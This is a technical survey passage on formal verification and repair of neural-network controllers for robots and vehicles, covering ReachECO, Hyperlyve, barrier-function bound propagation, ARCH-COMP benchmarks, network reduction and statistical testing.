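In the first two rows, the verifier can always find a worst violation at a corner of X. X has finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one already on the list. The network satisfies the rule there, so no violation remains. In a larger network, the worst violation can lie anywhere and can move when the weights change. For the original cart, it was at d = 2, well inside the range. All the positive results also require a verifier that returns the worst violation. With arbitrary counterexamples, the loop can run forever, as in the earlier θ − x example.

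The "no" in the last row comes from examples such as the rule that ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x, where the learner minimizes ReLU(−θ). Only a θ of −1 or less satisfies the rule everywhere. But a large enough positive θ satisfies it at any finite list of inputs and makes ReLU(−θ) zero, so the learner keeps raising θ and the verifier keeps returning a larger x. A robot's specification normally has a bounded range of states, which prevents x from growing without limit. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not settle this bounded case, which is the main application.

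### Controllers with one action per cell

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair method named after engineering change orders, the small patches that chip designers apply to a finished circuit. ReachECO is guaranteed to stop because it accepts only controllers that divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and choose the same action everywhere in a cell.

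*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) makes reachability analysis much simpler by adding a layer to the network that replaces each state with the limits of its cell. The paper's program, BBReach, finds the action for a whole cell by running the network once, so it has to over-approximate only the robot's motion. BBReach verified all 28 test cases. Polar, which also approximates the network, verified 24, though its controllers were trained separately. Larger networks barely increased BBReach's running time.

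ReachECO's experiments use a digital-circuit controller designed for low-power chips, from *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025). The controller compares each sensor reading with a series of thresholds, for example checking whether the gap is above 10 metres. Small lookup tables combine the yes-or-no answers, and the number of ones in the final layer determines the action. The thresholds form the cell boundaries.

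### Searching backwards for a safe action

ReachECO first runs forward reachability analysis. It follows boxes of states, splits them at cell boundaries and applies each cell's action. For a box B and action a, let Tube(B, a) contain every state the robot could pass through during the step, and Post(B, a) every state it could occupy at the end. The step passes if

Tube(B, a) ∩ U = ∅ and Post(B, a) ∩ L = ∅,

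where U is the set of forbidden states and L contains the losing states found so far. L can start out equal to U.

When a box fails, the program looks for another action that passes. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the robot safe for two steps. It continues backwards in this way, adding one step to the requirement each time. The search must find a safe action for every box that the robot could enter.

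Suppose a controller holds the car's closing speed at 50 metres per second from a gap of 15 metres. The gap shrinks to 10, then 5, then 0, so the check fails at 5 metres. Full braking, which takes 10 metres per second off the closing speed in each step, leaves a gap of 0.5 metres there, and the program accepts it for the moment. In the next step every action leads to a crash, so the program works backwards:

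| Gap where braking starts | Steps that must be safe | Gap after each step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, closing at 40 m/s | 1 | −3 | Crash |
| 5 m, closing at 50 m/s | 2 | 0.5, −3 | Crash |
| 10 m, closing at 50 m/s | 3 | 5.5, 2, −0.5 | Crash |
| 15 m, closing at 50 m/s | 4 | 10.5, 7, 4.5, 3 | Safe |

The repair changes the action at 15 metres, two steps before the one that failed the check.

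Some failures are false alarms. To limit the number of boxes, the program merges those that fall in the same cell, and the merged box may contain states that the robot never reaches. The program therefore repeats the step without merging before it searches backwards. If the failure disappears, the program does not change the controller and stops merging in that cell at that step.

Repairs can also conflict, because each cell can have only one action. For example, one cell in a corridor may include positions near the left wall, where the robot must turn right, and positions near the right wall, where it must turn left. ReachECO therefore records every safe option that the search found, and a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the recorded requirements. The solver prefers actions close to the original ones and spends at most 60 seconds improving its choice. If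 no choice works, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs to an earlier step, where the robot may be able to avoid the cell. It returns "unknown" if it cannot resolve a failure or a conflict even at the starting states.

The finished repair is a patch to the circuit:

new action = old action + Σ g_q(x)·Δ_q, summed over the repaired cells q.

Here g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the stored correction. The circuit adds the correction to its count of ones before converting the count to an action. The patch reuses the controller's existing threshold comparisons and runs in parallel with the controller, so it adds no delay. Outside the repaired cells, the controller's output is unchanged.

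### What ReachECO carries from round to round

CEGIS usually stores a counterexample as a single state. A new controller can behave correctly in that state and still fail in a nearby one, or enter a losing state one step later. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry repair a controller at one known counterexample state while keeping a separate set of states safe, but their method requires a special network architecture and does not look several steps ahead. A ReachECO constraint covers a whole box of states over several steps and lists the safe choices at each step. The failed controller always violates the new constraint, so the program cannot return to that controller while the constraint is in force.

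Each constraint specifies which actions, taken from a given box, keep the robot out of the forbidden states for a given number of steps. Because the constraints describe the robot's motion, they remain correct when the controller changes, unlike the conflicts that branch and bound records. A constraint can become unnecessary, however, if the robot never enters its box under the repaired controller. ReachECO never drops a constraint rooted in the starting states, but it may drop an older constraint that clashes with a new one rooted there. Once it has a certified controller, it also undoes changes in cells that the robot no longer visits.

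The program also accumulates losing states. If every allowed action from a box leads only to losing states, the program adds the box to L and tries to add the rest of its cell. In the car example, gaps of 5 and 10 metres at 50 metres per second are both losing. Once these states are in L, the program can reject an action that leads to them without searching several steps ahead. These states would remain losing under a stricter safety rule, but stronger brakes or a longer list of allowed actions could make some of them safe.

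Kresse and colleagues measured the benefit on cruise control with starting gaps of up to 30 metres. Verification and repair took 163 seconds on average when the program learned no losing states and 29 seconds when it learned them as it ran. Starting with a partial losing set computed in advance cut the time to 11 seconds, and starting with the exact set cut it to 3 seconds. The first two averages vary widely across the five controllers, but learning losing states also eliminated many of the deeper searches, which supports the explanation.

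### What the guarantees require

If ReachECO returns a controller, no trajectory from the analysed starting states enters a forbidden state within the T steps checked. If the reachable set at some step lies inside the set at the previous step, the guarantee also holds for all later steps. Both guarantees assume that Tube and Post contain every motion the robot can make. For tasks with a goal, they apply only until the robot reaches the goal.

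ReachECO always stops if the numbers of cells, allowed actions and steps are finite and the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. In outline, each repair excludes at least the current controller, and finitely many cells and actions allow only finitely many controllers. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary networks, because their weights can vary continuously.

The completeness guarantee is weaker in practice. ReachECO finds a repair whenever some controller on the same grid passes its safety check for T steps, but only if it tries every possible action. That controller must also avoid every state in the final L, so one that stays safe for T steps but ends in a known losing state doesn't count. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there can be so many actions. Their experiments use short lists of actions, which limits the guarantee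 to repairs that the search would explore, so an answer of "unknown" doesn't prove that the controller can't be repaired.

### Cruise control, docking and a car among obstacles

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control circuits, which had crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO certified all five for unlimited time, from starting states that cover about 96% of the safe region with gaps below 100 metres. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares ReachECO with other ways of repairing a controller for this task:

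| Method | Given the exact losing set? | Certified? | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only repair | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining, checked with BBReach | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining, checked with Teuber and colleagues' tool | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| Local network patches (REASSURE) | Yes | No verdict | 88 s | 1.2% |
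| More reinforcement learning (STLGym) | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

(The last two times cover repair only. The last three rows concern ReLU networks, so they start from a different controller.)

The extra reinforcement learning shows the danger of retraining. Its reward included the smallest gap so far, yet performance fell sharply in some of the five runs, and every checkpoint still crashed from some starting states near the losing set. REASSURE changed the controller's output in the fewest states, but the verifier could not analyse the patched network. Kresse and colleagues conclude that ReachECO makes smaller changes than retraining. It did change the output in a smaller share of states, but its average change was no smaller than that of the slower retraining method. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.036 for both the slower retraining method and ReachECO with the exact losing set,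 and 0.057 for ReachECO without that set.

ReachECO also had trouble with the larger range of gaps. When it had to choose among 11 actions without knowing the exact losing set, it needed to look 11 or more steps ahead, which was infeasible. The 19-second result depends on someone knowing that full braking is the right response.

The docking task uses the same spacecraft and speed limit as Mandal and colleagues, whose proofs extended 11 metres from the docking point. Kresse and colleagues started the craft 70 to 120 metres away along each axis and followed it for more than 850 one-second steps. They certified a distant region of starting positions, whereas Mandal and colleagues covered a full square around the docking point, so neither result includes the other.

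| Docking controller | Safe test runs before repair | Cells changed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 h |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 h |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 h |

The grid has about 690 million cells, so even the third repair changed less than 0.001% of them. Its patch still needed about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the 6,900 in the controller itself. The second controller passed without repair. It did break the safety rule in 4.4% of runs that started on a circle 130 metres out, but those failures began outside the certified region.

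In the third task, a car had to drive past two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells and certified the car in 42 seconds. Simulated trajectories almost never entered some of the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair removed a rare danger that testing had missed or corrected a false alarm caused by oversized reachable sets.

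### The price of using cells

Cells make the controller less precise. Suppose the cart's controller used cells half a metre wide. In the cell from 0.5 to 1 metre, no forward move is safe, because the cart might already be at 0.5. It would stop up to half a metre early. Smaller cells reduce this gap, but Tian and colleagues found that very small ones made verification much slower. ReachECO can't split a cell, so if no single action is safe throughout an important one, the engineer would have to train a new controller on a finer grid.

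The loss in performance is often small. Kresse and Lampert tested their circuits on five simulated walking and running tasks, and the circuits matched ordinary networks on four. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, the circuits' median score was about 7,500, compared with 11,500 for an ordinary network. A much larger circuit with finer thresholds reached 10,300. Training these circuits takes far more computation than running them and for now is feasible only in simulation.

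ReachECO may be unable to verify a controller that performs well on its task. One of the five tasks, Humanoid, has 376 inputs with 64 intervals each, which gives 64³⁷⁶ possible cells, but Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO only on simulated systems with two or four state variables. Engineers with a ReLU controller would also have to replace it before using the circuit patches.

### Repair or a runtime filter

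A runtime filter, such as the Hamilton-Jacobi filter on the small racing car, leaves the controller unchanged and switches to a backup controller when it predicts danger. Such a filter can work with an ordinary network, but Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) warn in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* that frequent switching can cause undesirable behaviour and reduce performance. They use data from the runtime filter to repair the original controller so that it needs fewer interventions.

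ReachECO's patch resembles a filter whose decisions engineers have worked out in advance. The robot needs no backup controller and makes no safety predictions while it moves, and the verifier has checked the patched controller as a whole. But the patch corrects actions only in states that the analysis reached. If a gust or a faulty sensor puts the robot in any other state, the patch leaves the original action unchanged. A filter could still intervene there if its model covered that state.

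## How large a problem can these methods handle, and what stops them?

Current tools can prove that simulated robots with a dozen state variables and controllers of a few hundred neurons obey given rules, usually over a few seconds of motion, but they can fail on a robot with four variables. The computation required depends on the network, the equations of motion, the number of control steps and how close the robot comes to a violation, as well as the number of variables. Some limits are theoretical, and faster computers cannot remove them.

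### What theory rules out

A program can always answer a single query about a ReLU network eventually, but it may take a long time. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, recall a proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete when linear inequalities define X and Y. A program can check a proposed counterexample in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, but no known algorithm can always find one that fast. The result concerns the hardest possible queries and doesn't establish how common they are. The ACAS Xu networks have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of phases, yet the best verifiers settle contest queries about them in under two minutes.

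*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching result for Lyapunov functions written as ReLU networks. Such a function is piecewise affine, which means it is made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Deciding whether it is valid is co-NP-complete. The "co" means that the question is whether the rule holds everywhere, rather than whether a violation exists. One counterexample is enough to show that a function is invalid, but there may be no short proof that a valid one is valid.

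Checking that V is positive is hard because a network can have a huge number of flat pieces, though it is easy once the corners of every piece are known. Checking that V decreases can be hard even on a single piece, because the robot's motion may involve squares and products of the state variables. A simpler network therefore doesn't guarantee a fast check. The completeness proof also assumes that a program can check any counterexample exactly and quickly, which is doubtful for equations with sines or for controllers with smooth neurons. Yarbrough and colleagues give no finite worst-case time for the decrease check.

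Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is undecidable for a closed loop that runs indefinitely, so no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. In their proof, a neural network imitates a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose program can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line when a counter is zero. The network's three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their next values. The robot in this construction only stores these outputs as its next state. The loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program halts.

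The network in this proof has six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop starts from one known state. The problem is therefore undecidable even with simple dynamics, a small network and an exact starting point. The counters can grow without limit, unlike a robot's position in a room. But Schilling and Zimmermann also cite Siegelmann and Sontag's older undecidability result for networks whose neurons output only numbers between 0 and 1. Those networks can store unlimited information in the digits of exact numbers, but no real sensor or computer has unlimited precision.

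Many checks remain possible despite undecidability. If the number of steps is fixed, the dynamics are linear and the controller is a ReLU network, the whole motion can again be checked with one finite query. Step-by-step simulation from a single starting state will also eventually find any violation, and Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to sets of starting states for some classes of dynamics, including piecewise-linear ones that can describe adaptive cruise control. If the robot is safe, however, such a search never ends. A one-step proof using a certificate can end it, but no method can produce a checkable certificate for every safe system.

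### Checking one linear region at a time

Hyperlyve, released in November 2026, deals with the two sources of difficulty separately. It first finds all the regions in which a ReLU Lyapunov function is linear, then checks the stability conditions in each.

The original cart shows why this helps. Its next distance d' is linear in d on each of the intervals from 0.5 to 2/3, 2/3 to 2, and 2 to 4. A linear function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends, so the verifier only has to run the controller at d = 0.5, 2/3, 2 and 4, which gives d' = 0.5, 2/3, 0 and 1. The minimum of 0, at d = 2, settles both the original query and the padded-wall version without any approximate bounds.

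With more variables, the intervals become many-sided regions with flat faces. Hyperlyve starts in one region and crosses each face into the next, switching the phase of the neurons that change there. Deeper layers divide the regions of earlier layers into smaller ones. Each smaller region lies within one larger region, so separate processor cores can work on different regions without exchanging information. Hyperlyve also reuses some work between neighbouring regions. To test whether a new region exists, it solves a linear program, starting from the solution for the previous region.

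In each region, Hyperlyve checks that V is positive at every corner other than the resting state. The decrease condition is

g · F(x) < 0,

where F(x) is the rate of change of the state and g is the slope of V, which is constant within the region. Only F can vary, so the verifier no longer has to approximate V. It bounds F over a box around the region, and if the bound is too loose, it uses a linear program to exclude the parts of the box that lie outside the region. If that also fails, it halves the box and repeats the process.

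Hyperlyve checks every region, so it can return a counterexample from each one that fails. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from weather research, Hyperlyve, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve then continued through the other regions and had 221 counterexamples after 12 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues add these to the training data but don't measure how many training rounds the extra counterexamples save.

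Hyperlyve's guarantee has two gaps. It leaves out a tiny box around the resting state, reaching 0.000001 in each direction, because rounding makes an exact check there impossible. Rival methods leave out much larger areas. The second gap is more serious. Yarbrough and colleagues say Hyperlyve certifies the whole domain under study, but their tests do not check that trajectories stay inside it. Li and colleagues include this condition in their stability query. A robot near the edge could leave the domain while V is still falling, so unless something else keeps it inside, the proof covers only a set of the form V < ρ that fits within the domain.

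### Why ten variables can take less time than four

The table shows Hyperlyve's results for four systems. "One check" is the time to verify a finished Lyapunov function, and the total appears to include training and all earlier checks.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Regions | One check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 neurons | 37 | 6.5 s | 11 s |
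| Lorenz system | 3 | none | 10,868 | 11.7 s | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 neurons | 3,010 | 143.2 s | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic in ten linked populations | 10 | none | 107 | about 3.3 s | 77 s |

The arm took more than 40 times as long as the epidemic model, even though it has fewer than half as many variables. One reason is the number of regions. The epidemic model's Lyapunov function has 24 neurons and could have almost 17 million combinations of phases, but the trained network had only 107 regions.

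The difficulty of a problem depends on more than the number of regions. The Lorenz system had more than three times as many regions as the arm, but each of the arm's regions took roughly 0.05 seconds to check, compared with 0.001 for the Lorenz system. The arm's equations contain sines, cosines and the inverse of a matrix that changes with the joint angles, and its controller adds 256 smooth neurons. The epidemic and Lorenz equations contain nothing more complicated than products of two variables, and neither system has a neural controller to bound.

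Training accounts for much of the rest. For epidemic models with three to ten variables, a single check took between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds, while the total time rose from 7 seconds to 77. The rise was uneven, with eight variables taking 30 seconds and nine taking 17. Even the arm's proof covers only a small range of motion, with joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the resting position.

Two general-purpose verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, were tested on the same finished functions. Both ran for an hour without an answer on the arm and on every epidemic model with seven or more variables. Alpha-beta-CROWN's running time also did not always rise with dimension, since it took 140 seconds with five variables and 22 seconds with six. Vibecheck was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system. Hyperlyve's developers ran these tests themselves, but they gave the other two tools a powerful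 GPU and ran Hyperlyve on ordinary processor cores.

The regional approach becomes impractical when there are too many regions. Yarbrough and colleagues also counted the regions of two controllers with eight inputs each, but did not verify any rule for them. The controller with two layers of 64 neurons had 734 regions, and the one with two layers of 256 had 6.4 million, which Hyperlyve found in just under 16 minutes. At the arm's rate of 0.05 seconds per region, checking 6.4 million regions would take about three and a half days.

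### Barrier functions with smooth neurons

Hyperlyve needs a ReLU certificate so that the slope is constant in each region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies barrier functions built from smooth neurons, whose slope changes everywhere. The barrier condition then multiplies two changing quantities, the slope of the barrier function h and the robot's motion.

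Their method replaces each product with a linear bound. Suppose a slope a lies between 1 and 2, and a speed b lies between 3 and 5. Since a − 1 and b − 3 are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying out (a − 1)(b − 3) ≥ 0 gives

ab ≥ 3a + b − 3.

The right side is linear, so the verifier can combine it with linear bounds on the network and on the equations of motion. It computes the bounds on the slope layer by layer with the chain rule. It then divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. In each piece, the bounds may prove that the condition holds or that it is violated. If they are too loose to do either, the verifier splits the piece along its longest edge.

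Vertovec and colleagues compared the method with the SMT solver dReal on identically trained networks, each for a different system:

| Hidden layers of the barrier function | Pieces examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
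| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Four of the networks have the same layers, but their times range from under two seconds to 36 minutes. The slowest of them took about 15 times as long as the network with 512 neurons. Most splitting happens where the barrier function or the invariance condition is close to zero, so a certificate that satisfies its conditions by a wide margin is faster to prove.

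All six proofs ran on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, so newer hardware could probably handle larger cases. The comparison leaves out alpha-beta-CROWN, which also accepts smooth networks, so it shows an advantage only over dReal. As with other control barrier functions, the proofs show only that a safe action exists in each certified state.

### Following the robot through time

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verifying systems that move continuously, has a category for robots and vehicles under neural control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four reachability tools on 12 benchmark problems. The table gives some of the larger and harder ones:

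| Benchmark | State variables | Controller | Motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 neurons | 10 s, 50 steps | Proved by three tools in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | Proved by CORA in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
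| Cart-pole | 4 | size not stated | 10 s, 500 steps | Proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | No proof for the full starting set |

The quadrotor has the most variables of any system that the tools proved safe. CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the rule only after its developers made the range of each starting position and velocity 100 times narrower. How a tool represents sets can therefore matter as much as the size of the problem. The starting set leaves out much of what a real quadrotor might encounter, since the aircraft always begins level and without rotating.

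The cart-pole has only four variables, but its controller acts 50 times a second. Each step can add to the overestimate, and the proof has to cover 500 steps. CORA succeeded after its developers reduced the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the docking problem to its curved speed limit, which no other benchmark has. The choice of starting states probably contributes. At the nearest corner of the starting area, 99 metres from the target, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the craft can start at up to 0.396, so even a slight overestimate of its speed would cross the limit. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting speeds, the tool proved in seven seconds that the craft obeys the limit. CORA's reachable set also grew out of control, even though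 the simulated trajectories looked stable.

Violations were much easier to find. Three tools refuted the rule for a simulated aeroplane, which also has 12 state variables, in two to seven seconds. Each needed only one trajectory that broke the rule. CORA and JuliaReach also confirmed their violations with a set-based calculation, since an ordinary simulation is only approximate.

The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously rather than at fixed intervals. With this model, it found a violation for a pendulum that the other three tools had proved safe, so changing the model's timing alone can reverse the result.

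The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The main change was in speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The organisers call for harder benchmarks with larger networks, but the existing ones still include problems that no tool can fully solve.

### Larger controllers and cameras

Of the ARCH-COMP controllers that the tools verified and whose sizes Sasaki and colleagues state, the largest single network is the unicycle's, with 500 neurons. Its starting set is tiny, with a position range of 5 centimetres in each direction if distances are in metres. No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation, where they don't have to track errors from one control step to the next. Controllers that choose one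 action per cell partly avoid this limit but are less precise.

Cameras are a bigger obstacle. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs even in black and white, which is far too many for splitting the input ranges to work. It is also hard to specify which images a robot could see from a given position in every kind of light and weather. None of the 12 benchmarks uses a camera, and there seem to be no closed-loop proofs that start from raw pixels.

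Engineers can replace the image input with a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway. In one approach, a generative model turns those numbers into a realistic picture, and the verifier analyses that model and the controller together. Yarbrough and colleagues included a network built this way, TaxiNet, in their region-counting tests. This version had two inputs and 1,064 neurons, and Hyperlyve found its 280,217 regions in 78 seconds. They didn't verify its driving. A proof using this approach would cover only pictures that the generative model can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

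The alternative is to leave the camera out of the proof and assume a limit on the error of its position estimate, as Lin and colleagues do in their Hamilton-Jacobi analysis. The verifier can then work with a few state variables, but someone has to justify the error limit separately. Distance sensors with a few beams are easier to include in the proof. Yang, Dai and colleagues did this with the quadrotor's six lidar rays, though that proof was slow.

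### How far reuse moves the limits

Reusing results makes a series of queries faster, but in the worst case each extra neuron of unknown phase still doubles the number of cases. A verifier that is twice as fast can therefore handle one more such neuron in the same time. By this estimate, conflict reuse, which made the docking queries almost twice as fast, gains about one neuron. IVAN's best average result, 9.5 times as fast, gains about three, and Olive's best, 35 times as fast, gains about five.

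The same applies to splitting the state space. Halving the width of every box multiplies the number of boxes by four with two variables, by 16 with four, and by 4,096 with 12. Real problems usually need fewer boxes than this, because verifiers split only where the bounds are too loose. Reuse can also let queries close to the time limit finish within it, as it did for two of the docking queries.

Some reused results remove a source of growth in the verification problem. VerSAILLE's invariant makes the length of the trip irrelevant, and ReachECO's losing states let it avoid searching many steps ahead. Both are facts about the robot's motion, so they remain valid after the network is retrained. The linear regions that Hyperlyve finds belong to one particular network, so it has to find them again in every training round and can reuse only the counterexamples.

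### Training a network that is easier to verify

Certified training, the approach behind CT-BaB, changes the network to make it easier to verify. The training loss can include the verifier's bounds because linear bound propagation consists of ordinary matrix operations, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the bounds. An exact solver such as dReal doesn't provide this gradient.

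Li and colleagues report that a model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane can be verified five times faster after certified training than after CEGIS training, but they give no times. Shi and colleagues' times for the same kind of quadrotor imply a factor of about 80. The two comparisons may use different baselines or versions of the method, so the size of the speedup is uncertain.

The ARCH-COMP navigation task offers a separate comparison of two controllers of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with weight updates computed on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. The second was easier to verify with all three verification tools, but the size of the benefit depended on the tool. CORA verified the second controller in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times as fast as the first. CROWN-Reach took 22 seconds for the second and 135 for the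 first. JuliaReach verified the second in eight seconds but could not verify the first.

Engineers have to plan for verification before they train a controller, because the method can't help with a finished one unless they are willing to retrain it. The loss also rewards behaviour that is easy to bound, which may not be the behaviour that performs best. Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how well the two navigation controllers drive, so their results don't show whether training with this loss makes driving worse.

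### Replacing the network with a smaller one

Network reduction verifies a smaller substitute and leaves the original controller unchanged. The program in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) looks for neurons in the same layer whose outputs are nearly equal for every input in X. It removes them and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer.

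Suppose three neurons always output between 0.98 and 1 on X, and the next neuron multiplies these outputs by 2, −1 and 3. Their combined contribution then lies between

2(0.98) − 1 + 3(0.98) = 3.90 and 2(1) − 0.98 + 3(1) = 4.02.

The program deletes the three neurons and adds the interval from 3.90 to 4.02 to the next neuron's input. Every output of the original network remains possible in the reduced one, so a proof for the reduced network also holds for the original. A counterexample for the reduced network may be spurious, because the interval can include values that the three neurons never produce together. For example, if their outputs are always equal, their true contribution lies between 3.92 and 4.

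The neuron merging used in CEGAR relies on the signs of the weights and mostly applies to ReLU networks. Ladner and Althoff's method also works with smooth neurons, many of which output almost exactly 0 or 1 over a range of inputs. They report that it can cut networks to a fraction of their original size with little loss of precision, and that verification time falls by a similar proportion. An earlier method that grouped similar neurons had to keep 80% to 90% of them to guarantee error limits.

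The reduced network is valid only for the X that produced it, so a new specification generally needs a new reduction. It should remain valid if X shrinks, by the same reasoning as for conflicts. For a moving robot, the set of possible states changes at every control step, so the program would have to repeat the reduction each time. Reducing the network also leaves the number of state variables and the length of the motion unchanged. The gains are likely to be largest for image networks, where neighbouring pixels often have similar values, and smaller for a controller with two layers of 64 neurons.

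### Accepting a small probability of failure

Statistical methods avoid the growth in computation by giving up certainty. If a robot fails on a randomly chosen run with probability p, then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. After 1,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%. Reaching the same confidence that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables the robot has or how large its network is, and the controller can take camera images if the simulator can produce them.

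Testing can miss rare failures. Nath and colleagues' quadcopter collided in seven of a million simulations, so a test of 1,000 runs would have shown no collisions more than 99% of the time. The estimated failure rate also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and conformal prediction has the same limitation. The airship passed its tests because random wind almost never produced the dangerous gusts.

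Statistical evidence can also be reused after some changes. If the engineer tightens the safety rule, the program can check the stored trajectories against the new rule without running new simulations. If the range of starting states shrinks, the runs that began inside the new range are still a random sample of it, though a smaller one. If the controller is retrained, the old runs no longer count as evidence about it. Running the retrained controller from the starting states that led to failures is a useful check, but those states are not a random sample, and a controller trained to pass them will probably do better there than elsewhere.
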